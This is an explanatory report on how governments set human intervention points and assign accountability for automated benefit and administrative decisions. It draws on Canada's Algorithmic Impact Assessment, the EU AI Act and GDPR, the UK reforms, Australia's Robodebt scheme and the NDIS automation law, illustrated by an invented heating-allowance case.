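# Human intervention points and accountability for automated decisions in government

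## What an automated government decision is and who answers for it

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a person's rights, benefits or duties. Governments use these systems to grant and refuse benefits, sort visa applications, rank people waiting for housing and select claims for fraud checks. Some apply a few rules that a programmer wrote. Others use statistical models trained on past cases, or language models that read and write text. Whatever the technique, an agency has to decide where a person can inspect, change or stop the software's work (an intervention point), and which official answers for wrong outcomes. Both problems existed before computers, because ministers have always acted through clerks, but software increases the scale and adds steps at which nobody is present.

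### One application, from intake to appeal

In this invented example, a 74-year-old widow applies online for a winter heating allowance for low-income households.

At intake, software checks that she has filled in every field. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains the federal rules for departments that automate decisions, classes this check as clerical and outside those rules. If she had phoned, a speech tool might have transcribed and summarised the call. The European Union's AI Act treats software that evaluates a person's claim to public benefits as "high-risk", which brings extra duties, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of such software. The extra duties don't apply to a call summary if the case handler was present and can check it.

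Next the system sends her claim to an office and gives it a place in the queue. The Commission classes ranking claims as high-risk, at least where staff or money are short, because a low place can delay help with January's bills until April. It does not class routing them to an office as high-risk.

The next step is data matching. The software searches for the claimant in the tax, pension and population registers and joins the records, often by fuzzy matching, which accepts names and dates that are nearly the same. Suppose it attaches the income of another woman with the same surname and a birth date that differs by one digit, and nothing in the file marks the match as doubtful. A scoring model then flags the claim for a fraud check because the file shows income the claimant did not declare. A case handler takes over the check, but the Commission still classes flagging tools as high-risk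 because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

At the decision stage, the system compares the income with the legal limit and recommends a refusal. A delegate (an official given the power to decide by law or by the agency head) accepts the recommendation, or the system issues the refusal with no official involved. The software fills in a notice that gives the reason, income above the limit, and explains how to appeal. On appeal, a second official opens the file. If he applies the same rules to the same joined record, he will get the same refusal. To find the mistake, he has to check the registers that the record was joined from.

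So the widow lost her allowance at the matching stage, before anyone had looked at her claim. *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations to find the step that produces or "overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. It adds that someone who only feeds data into a system has no meaningful part in the decision. The guidance predates the UK's 2025 reform, but the advice suits any agency that wants to know where its decisions are made.

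The figures for the allowance are all invented. The agency receives 100,000 applications a year, and the system recommends 80,000 grants and 20,000 refusals. It is wrong in 2% of the grants, or 1,600 cases, and 10% of the refusals, or 2,000 cases. The agency could truthfully report that its system gets 96.4% of cases right, even though one in ten refused households was entitled to the money. A full human review takes 30 minutes and a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, so reviewing every application would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 33 reviewers.

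### Rules, predictive models and language models

The income ceiling is a fixed rule. A person wrote it, the same inputs always give the same output, and when the result is wrong the fault lies in the rule, its coding or the data. The Canadian guide excludes a system that applies an age limit of 18 stated plainly in a regulation, because the system replaces nobody's judgment. The guide does cover a rule that staff devised from their own experience and discretion, even if the code is simple. It would probably exclude the heating allowance's income ceiling, but it might well cover a rule that counts two adults at one address as a single household, since somebody had to judge what living together means.

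The fraud flag comes from a predictive model whose weights are derived from past claims that investigators marked as irregular. Nobody wrote a rule that undeclared income and a recent change of address are suspicious together. If investigators checked some districts more closely than others, the weights reflect that difference. The model outputs a probability for claims like the widow's, and her claim is delayed only because an official chose a cut-off.

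A language model can summarise an applicant's file, draft the notice or answer a case handler's questions. It can also omit the one line that matters or assert something that the file does not contain, and these errors read as fluently as accurate text. Regulators classify these uses differently. Canada's rules cover summaries of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. The Commission treats a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefit decision as a narrow procedural aid, exempt from the high-risk duties, on condition that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. But agencies buy summarising tools so that staff can read less, and a handler who goes back to the reports every time saves little time. The Commission also exempts a chatbot that tells a handler the applicant's age, but treats one that answers legal questions about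 her entitlement as high-risk. These classifications may change, as *Essential Services Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, described the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification as a draft still open for comment in mid-2026.

### Decision support and solely automated decisions

Lawyers distinguish decision support from solely automated decisions by the role people play. In decision support, the system recommends, scores or ranks, and an official makes the decision. A solely automated decision has no meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful here if the person has the authority, time, information and competence to change the result.

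Data protection law in Europe and Britain applies its special rules on automated decisions only to solely automated ones. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, *Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Applying that test includes considering how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of things like a person's economic situation or health. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, by the regulator, the ICO, lists three conditions for the rules to apply: the system makes a decision about a person, the effect is legal or similarly significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. Token involvement is not enough, according to the European guidelines quoted in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths.

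Human review of the invented allowance could easily become a token gesture. If the agency hired four reviewers instead of 33 and had them approve every case, they would have 6,000 hours a year between them, or 3.6 minutes per application. All 100,000 decisions would carry an official's name. But the reviewer of the widow's case would only have time to see an income above the ceiling, and nowhere near enough to open the tax register and notice that the income belongs to someone else.

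Other definitions reach further. The Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from an alliance of governments and civil society groups, counts hybrid systems in which algorithms carry out only some of the decision-making. Canada's rules, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, cover any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The difference affects how agencies behave. A British agency that adds a reviewer, and can show that the review is real, takes its system out of the special rules, so it has a reason to describe thin review as thick. A Canadian department gains nothing of the kind by adding a reviewer, because a system with a human in the loop is still in scope. (How much human control it then needs depends on the system's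 impact level, a rating of the harm it could do.)

### Accountability as a relation

Agencies often call their systems accountable, but the word has two meanings. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for officials who behave openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which somebody can call them to account. A person affected by an automated decision needs the mechanism. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a checkable definition of it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

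An accountability relationship usually has three stages. The actor informs the forum, the forum questions the account or the conduct, and the forum judges. Some scholars end the definition there, but Bovens includes the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition covers ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister. Openness alone does not meet the definition. If the agency published the code of its matching tool, nobody would yet have a duty to defend that code before a body able to ask questions about it.

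If the software is treated as the actor, it can give an account of a sort. A rule engine can print the rule it applied, and a language model can write a paragraph of reasons and respond to follow-up questions. That covers the first stage and perhaps some of the second. But justifying a decision means defending a choice that could have gone another way, and people made all the choices behind the widow's refusal (how loose a match to accept, where to set the cut-off). The software doesn't face consequences either. If the agency switches it off or retrains it, the agency and the applicants bear the effects.

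Bovens allows organisations as actors, so software is not ruled out merely because it isn't human. The agency differs from software in that the law binds it, a court can order it to pay, and parliament can summon the people who run it. A statute could conceivably give software legal personality and a fund to pay damages from, but a forum would still want to question the person who filled the fund and put the system into service.

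The people involved are also hard to hold to account, because there are so many of them. Ministry lawyers drafted the ceiling, a contractor built the matching tool, a data team set its tolerance, a manager chose the cut-off for the fraud flag and a delegate clicked "accept". Each can truthfully explain their own part, but none of these explanations covers the whole refusal. Political theorists, following Dennis Thompson's 1980 article, call this the problem of many hands. An automated system makes it worse, because everyone involved can say that the system decided, and no forum can make the system answer for the decision. Critics of such systems most often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts by automatic calculation.

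Canada assigns the duties to a specific office. Before its 2025 revision, the directive made the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person named by the department's head, responsible for the impact assessment, notices, explanations, testing and recourse. Non-compliance could lead to any measure allowed under the Financial Administration Act. The revision strengthened senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

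In Bovens's terms, the directive provides an actor with obligations and possible consequences, but the forum is weaker. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issues the rules, decides the consequences, while the directive requires that refused applicants be told about any existing recourse. The Open Government Partnership goes further and wants members of the public to be able to trigger the accountability mechanism themselves.

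### The main instruments and their dates

Canada, the United States and Australia regulate their own agencies' automated decisions largely through internal policy, while the EU and the UK use legislation. An applicant can usually rely on legislation in court. An internal policy binds officials, but courts vary in how far they will enforce it.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Point 5(a) of the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved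 the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product law. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

For a benefits agency, a third date, 2 August 2030, may matter more. The duties apply to a system already in service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by the 2030 date in any case. A heating-allowance system launched in the EU this winter and left unchanged could therefore run until then without meeting them. Meanwhile, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces, protects people against solely automated decisions. A refusal that an official really did consider,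 however quickly, also falls outside that article, leaving the applicant with ordinary national administrative law.

The UK generally prohibited automated decisions, with some exceptions, but now permits them with safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026). Decisions that involve special category data, such as health records, remain under tighter limits. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions, and on 31 March the regulator opened a consultation on matching guidance, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

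Canada's directive dates from March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to it. The American document is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House body that directs federal agencies' management. Australia's is the Digital Transformation Agency's policy for the responsible use of AI in government.

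| Instrument | Binding force | Main duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding policy for about 97 federal institutions | Assess impact before launch, then give notice, explanation and recourse to match | In force; last amended 24 June 2025 |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Law in all member states | No solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, outside narrow exceptions | In force |
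| EU: AI Act | Law in all member states, with fines | Risk controls and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims | Mostly applicable; high-risk duties start 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (products); public-authority systems already in service have until 2 August 2030 |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Law | Inform the person, hear her objections, and let her obtain human intervention and contest the decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
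| US: OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal executive agencies | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeal for "high-impact" AI | Issued April 2025; the one-year deadline for these practices passed in April 2026 |
| Australia: policy for the responsible use of AI in government | Mandatory for most federal agencies | Name accountable officials and publish a statement on AI use | In effect since September 2024; second version since December 2025 |

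## Checking that the law lets a machine decide

Software can refuse the widow's heating allowance only if the law gives somebody the power to refuse it and lets a machine use that power. An agency's lawyers check who holds the power, whether that person can delegate it, whether the law lets a computer exercise it, and whether the decision requires discretion or judgement, in that order. An agency that starts with the last question may build a system that suits the decision but that nobody has the legal authority to use.

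Suppose the Act behind the invented allowance has three provisions. The Secretary, who heads the department, must pay an applicant whose household income is below the ceiling. The Secretary may pay an applicant above it if a refusal would cause serious hardship. The Secretary can delegate both powers to the department's officers. The first two steps are then quick, because the power belongs to the Secretary and case handlers can hold it as delegates. A program can't be a delegate because it is not an officer. British ministers don't need a written delegation, because the courts accepted in a 1943 case, *Carltona*, that civil servants act in the minister's name. However, the judges in that case had human officials in mind.

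The third step therefore usually needs a clause about computers. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, which dates from 2001, lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats each result as the Secretary's own decision. A British Act of 1998 similarly lets a computer make social security decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of federal legislation with such clauses, some of which include safeguards while others only give permission. An agency generally needs no clause for a program that only calculates, recommends an outcome or sends a notice, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the official commentary on a disability insurance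 bill.

The provisions differ at the fourth step. The income ceiling needs arithmetic. The hardship provision gives the official a choice, which lawyers call discretion. Deciding whether two adults at one address form a household falls in between, because the official must judge what the facts amount to but cannot choose the outcome. The answer can also change after a system launches. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, software kept cancelling jobseekers' payments after a 2022 amendment gave officials discretion.

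### When no person forms the decision

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter stating that a lump sum of about A$839,000, interest included, would clear his debt. An officer had typed some details into a program that generated letters from a template, and he did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid. The tax office then told him that it had never waived the rest of the interest and he still owed it.

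The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office in 2018, by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. Justice Kerr, dissenting, warned that officials could disown what they had sent by saying they had been thinking something else. He also expected automated systems to make it harder to maintain that every decision comes from a human mind.

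The majority's test could hurt the widow too. If the agency sent a refusal that nobody had considered, and no clause made it the Secretary's decision, a court might not recognise the letter as a decision. She could complain that nobody had decided her claim, but she could not easily attack the reasons in the letter. The legal status of a grant would be just as doubtful. It is uncertain how far the case reaches, because it concerned a letter sent by mistake and not a system that an agency had authorised to decide. Clauses like section 6A remove the doubt about whether a decision exists, because under them the missing mental process no longer matters.

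### Limits in Germany, Finland, the EU and Britain

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (room to apply an open term such as "suitable"). The income ceiling would pass this test, but the hardship provision would not. The section doesn't govern taxes or most social benefits, which have their own codes. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions. The authority must still consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would miss. If the widow had typed into the form that she lived on her pension alone, the agency would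 have had to consider that statement.

Finland passed a law after its Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. Since May 2023, Finnish authorities have been able to automate a matter that needs no case-by-case consideration, or one in which an official has already assessed the part that needs it. For the hardship provision, an officer could record whether a refusal would cause hardship, and the program could do the rest. People must write the processing rules in advance, which excludes models that derive rules from past cases. An applicant who did not get everything she asked for must be able to request a review, which an official must decide.

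The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, adds a separate condition. Its Article 22, which the law firm Hogan Lovells calls a default prohibition, has three exceptions: a contract, explicit consent, or a national or EU law that authorises the decision and protects the person. A benefit is hardly a contract, and someone who needs the money cannot freely refuse consent, so a benefits agency depends on the third exception. Its statute must therefore both authorise the automated decision and provide the safeguards.

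Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to Britain's switch from prohibition to safeguards. It argued in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose an existing right for most decisions. techUK, an industry association, defended the new rules in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) because they distinguish low-risk from high-risk decisions. If the heating allowance paid more to people with a chronic illness, the agency would still face the tighter limits on special category data. Articles 22A to 22D only lift a restriction and give no department the power to decide anything, so a British agency still needs a provision like the one of 1998.

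| Law | May software decide alone? | Discretion or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 6A (social security) | Yes, and the decision counts as the Secretary's | No express limit |
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if a legal provision permits it | Excluded |
| Finland, rules of 2023 | Yes, under rules that people wrote in advance | Only after an official has assessed that part |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | No, apart from narrow exceptions | No separate rule |
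| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, with safeguards; tighter limits for special category data | No separate rule |

### Robodebt

Section 6A was in force throughout Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the scheme was still unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used the scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings. The program compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the yearly pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures disagreed and the person gave no further information, the program divided the yearly pay by 26 and applied the average to each fortnight.

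Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then claims benefits for the other sixteen fortnights of the year and truthfully declares no income. Her yearly pay is A$15,000, which averages A$577 a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned that average in every fortnight on benefits, A$9,231 in all, and demand that she repay the benefits she would have lost with that income. The law calculated entitlement fortnight by fortnight, so an average could not prove what someone with irregular work was entitled to.

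Officials had sometimes used averages before, but a compliance officer had examined each discrepancy and could ask the employer for payslips. The new process removed that officer. Recipients got a letter and had to go online and find evidence that was often years old. If they did nothing, the average became the basis of a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department planned about 783,000 of these checks in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year done by hand.

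In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that spreading income across a year did not fit the legislation. The proposal submitted to cabinet in early 2015 nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal set aside debts based on averaged income. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the reasoning helped few people beyond each applicant. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised against averaging, but the department left the advice as a draft. In November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against averaging, the government stopped using it as the sole basis for debts. It then conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient.

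When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023, calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its findings concern officials and ministers far more than software. People had received legal advice and proceeded without acting on it, and cabinet had approved a proposal that misdescribed the legal position. Section 6A could make a computer's debt notice the Secretary's decision, but that decision still needed evidence that a debt existed. A delegate who had averaged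 the same income by hand would have acted just as unlawfully.

Two of the Commission's 57 recommendations deal with automation. Recommendation 17.1 is that the Commonwealth "should consider" legislating for a consistent legal framework. Where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is that the Commonwealth should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and usability. Since the recommendations were only to consider these changes, the government accepted both without promising a law.

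### The reform since 2023

The government opened its consultation in November 2024. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper conceded that complaints and appeals had come too late in Robodebt, since great harm can occur before a tribunal or court stops a system. It set out safeguards for before launch and while a system runs, so that finding errors would not be left to applicants alone. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised 41 public submissions. Respondents wanted clear ways for people to intervene at different stages, including to replace incorrect decisions. In the accompanying survey, 85% thought it very important that a human could fix an automated error, but only 20 people answered.

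A framework was slow to follow. Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorised to automate decisions and reported in January 2026 that only four disclosed doing so, according to *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a report on the technology news site iTnews. By then there was also a new dispute in aged care, over a tool that became mandatory in November 2025. The tool classified older people's funding, and human assessors could not override it. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety.

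On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. *No more Robodebt*, in the medical news outlet The Medical Republic, reported that the bill would implement both recommendations. The article also states that the government has still not committed to safeguards. This overlooks July's announcement, though the government had not yet produced a law. The bill differs most from existing practice in its override provisions. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions across the whole of government, together with a fast right to review. Chaney contrasts this with the late concession in aged care, which lets people change only "clearly incorrect" results. That standard would not let an assessor change a classification they think is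 probably wrong. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, so for now hers mainly shows what the government's framework could contain.

### Automating discretion in the NDIS

Less than three weeks earlier, Parliament had given the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) an unusually broad power to automate. The bill passed on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS website. The automation provisions took effect a week later.

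iTnews had reported that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", and the text bears this out. The Parliament of Australia memorandum reproduces the definition, which covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement. The agency's chief executive authorises the program in writing and cannot delegate that power, and the law treats the program's action as the chief executive's own.

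The restriction is on how the program reaches its answer. For each evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument", which is in effect a decision tree. For example, circumstances A to D might always lead to a yes and E to H always to a no. Every other case goes to a person. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect. The memorandum gives the example of low-value equipment, which the program could approve if the price is under a threshold, the item is on an approved list and the purchase fits the participant's plan.

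The chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, for everyone who fits the description, and the program does not weigh anything. A participant may match circumstance E but also have an unusual reason that the tree's author did not foresee. The program refuses her automatically, because only unmatched cases go to a person. A human delegate with a true discretion would have had to consider her reason.

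A participant's remedies come after the decision is made. The chief executive can substitute a different decision if the program's was not "correct or preferable", a lower bar than "clearly incorrect", and can backdate it to the day of the original. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, nonetheless argued that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review. The bill formally keeps existing review rights but does not create any for decisions that had none. One provision gives his concern some support. The NDIS law normally bars officials from reviewing decisions they were involved in making, but the chief executive may personally review the program's decisions, so the person who approved the decision tree could also be the participant's internal reviewer.

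For now the power covers four provisions, on the content of older plans, payments, claims and maximum prices. The minister can add others through an instrument that either house of Parliament can reject, and the government is considering adding age and residency requirements. It left out the new planning system because the process was unsettled. Chaney told Parliament that automated tools would determine eligibility and then the level of support. That goes beyond the four provisions, but the minister could add it. According to the Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the House of Representatives also required the agency to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Senate changes in the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future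 Generations)* (2026) do not address automation, but they require the agency to tell people that a debt exists and why, and to give participants 28 days to respond.

One argument for such a power is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. Spending one minute on each would take 11,000 hours, more than seven years' work for a reviewer on the illustrative 1,500-hour year. The other argument is consistency. The Attorney-General's Department cites a 2004 report in which the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, attributed wrong decisions to complex and frequently amended laws, staff turnover, pressure of work and limited training. Two delegates may also interpret "serious hardship" differently for similar applicants. A published decision tree treats those applicants alike and lets outsiders criticise the rule, which they can't do with the unwritten habits of hundreds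 of officials.

But the same paper warns that staff may apply fixed criteria to cases they should decide on their merits, and may lose the skill to notice when this happens. A coding error also affects every applicant who fits the rule, as the averages did in Robodebt. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister promised to automate only benefit decisions that are straightforward and need no discretion. The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) described the same bill as enabling automation of "any and all decisions on benefits". The minister's promise does not bind her successors, so the limit depends on the wording of the Act.

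High volume is a much stronger reason to automate payment decisions than discretionary ones. Payment claims arrive in the hundreds of thousands and mostly depend on dates, prices and remaining budgets. If 3,000 applicants a year asked for the invented allowance on grounds of hardship, full human review at 30 minutes each would take 1,500 hours, the work of one reviewer. Consistency is still a good reason to give that reviewer written guidance, and perhaps a program that shows how colleagues decided similar cases, but the agency can provide both without letting the program refuse applications.

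## Rating the stakes to set the level of human control

Even where the law lets a computer program decide, an agency has to choose how closely people will control it. Full human review of the hypothetical heating allowance would take about 33 reviewers, and few agencies will pay for that in every scheme. Governments therefore make agencies rate the harm a system could do, and they reserve the strictest human control for the highest ratings. Canada uses a points score with four levels. The EU, the United States and the UK use yes-or-no tests.

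### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for every system that the federal directive on automated decisions covers. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to control the risk.

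The raw impact score is the total from the risk questions, up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people for up to 52. The impact questions cover rights, health, dignity and income, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Questions about the project account for up to 22 points, for instance if it serves disadvantaged groups or needs new legal authority. The rest cover the system (up to 17 points), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

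The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points. Ten are for consulting people inside and outside the department, and the other 67 are for measures on data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, such as an audit trail and a way to challenge decisions. A department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62. The final score, as a percentage of 169, sets the level.

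The register matching and the fraud model bring the hypothetical allowance system under the directive, even if the income ceiling alone would not. Suppose the department gives the system a raw score of 90 out of 169, which is 53%, or Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 13.5 from the raw score, leaving 76.5, which is 45%, or Level II.

The deduction is 15% of the raw score, not a flat 15 points. An assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department, shows this with a raw score of 54 and a final score of 46. Taking 15% off 54 gives 45.9, while taking off 15 points would have given 39.

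### What each level requires

| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may | Assistant deputy minister | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system may | Assistant deputy minister | At least one |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person | Deputy head | At least one |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person | Treasury Board | At least two |

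The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive allows a system at Level I or II to decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must have specific human intervention points, and a person must make the final decision. In the worked example, a person would have to decide the widow's claim at Level III, but the deduction lowers the system to Level II. The system could then refuse her claim on its own, although the department would still owe her an individual explanation.

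The approvals in the table come from Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the amendment of 24 June 2025. The 2023 text required no approval at Levels I and II. The draft kept the boundary between Levels II and III but specified more on both sides. At Levels I and II, staff would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would also have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness, and would receive recurring training that covers the technology. The adopted wording may differ in places, but the 2026 version of the assessment tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

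The clause numbers have changed. Clause 6.1.1 now covers publishing the assessment, 6.1.3 reviewing and approving updates to it, 6.3.7 peer review, and 6.3.12 legal advice, which must begin at the concept stage. If the clauses are still in the draft's order, human involvement is at 6.3.13 and approvals are at 6.3.14. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, published in the vendor-run Button Newsletter, gave June 2026 as the compliance deadline.

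The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) presents the extra sign-off as a way to increase and verify compliance. It also proposes, for a separate directive, a list of uses that the government should not permit whatever their score, such as police action against someone based only on a model's prediction of crime.

### Weak points of the score

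Because the tool adds up points from six areas, severe harm to people cannot produce a Level III rating alone. A system with every point for impact and for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 26 more from other areas to reach Level III. A system with no points in either area could still reach Level III, because the other four areas offer 109 points. High scores in different areas probably tend to go together, since a program that can ruin someone's finances usually holds a lot of personal data about them. But a simple program with few data sources could wrongly cut off thousands of people and still be rated Level II.

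Departments also score their own projects, and many answers depend on judgement. One question proposed in the 2024 review is how serious it would be for people if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, on a scale from little impact to very high. In the invented allowance example, the system wrongly refuses 2,000 households a year. Two teams could rate this differently in good faith. One might call it moderate because the households can appeal, and the other might call it high because the appeal could end after the winter.

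A team that doesn't know an answer has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. For risk questions, it can understate the risk, because a team that never investigated a problem with its data can score lower than a team that looked and found one. Departments repeat the assessment just before launch, when they should know more, but by then they have built or bought the system and have less reason to look for problems.

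The incentives are strongest near a threshold. For a system with a raw score of 90, the 62nd mitigation point lowers the risk score by 13.5 points. The deduction moves any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II. For the allowance, that point determines whether officials must make 100,000 decisions a year, which would take up to 33 reviewers if they examined each case fully. A manager with 61 points would naturally recheck the doubtful answers.

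The purchasing department's assessment may partly illustrate this. The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. On that scale, the department's 37 mitigation points were the lowest score that earned the deduction. However, its system would have been at Level II with or without the deduction, so the department had little to gain, and a single assessment can't establish a pattern.

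The deduction is reasonable because it gives departments a reason to consult people and check their data early, and it is small enough that a system with all 169 risk points still scores 85% and stays at Level IV. However, some of the measures that earn points, such as offering recourse, are compulsory anyway, and others improve the project without making any particular decision more accurate. Proof that the matching tool rarely joins the wrong records would be a better reason to remove the official from the widow's case than a completed privacy assessment.

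The government has also revised the scoring over time, and the responsible team called the tool a work in progress, according to World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group. A raw score of 70 was 56% on the 2024 scale, or Level III, and is 41% now, or Level II. The newer questionnaire has more points available, so the lower percentage doesn't prove that the standard has loosened. Readers need to know which scale a department used before they can compare published scores from different years.

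### Reassessment and peer review

Only a new assessment can change a system's level. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. After that they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's scope guide lists examples of such changes, including upgrading the system's analytical capabilities and applying it to a different group of clients. Maintenance, security patches and moving to another host do not count, nor does retraining a model if its capabilities stay much the same.

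The exemption for retraining is risky. Suppose a retrained fraud model raised the share of wrong refusals in the invented allowance from 10% to 15%. Another 1,000 entitled households a year would lose their money, but the department could fairly describe the model as doing the same job. The directive's required monitoring might detect the increase, but the retraining wouldn't trigger a reassessment. The guide's examples don't mention changes in the law either, although such a change made Australia's automatic cancellations of jobseekers' payments unlawful. A system rated too low may also get less scrutiny afterwards, because departments may review assessments more often at Levels III and IV.

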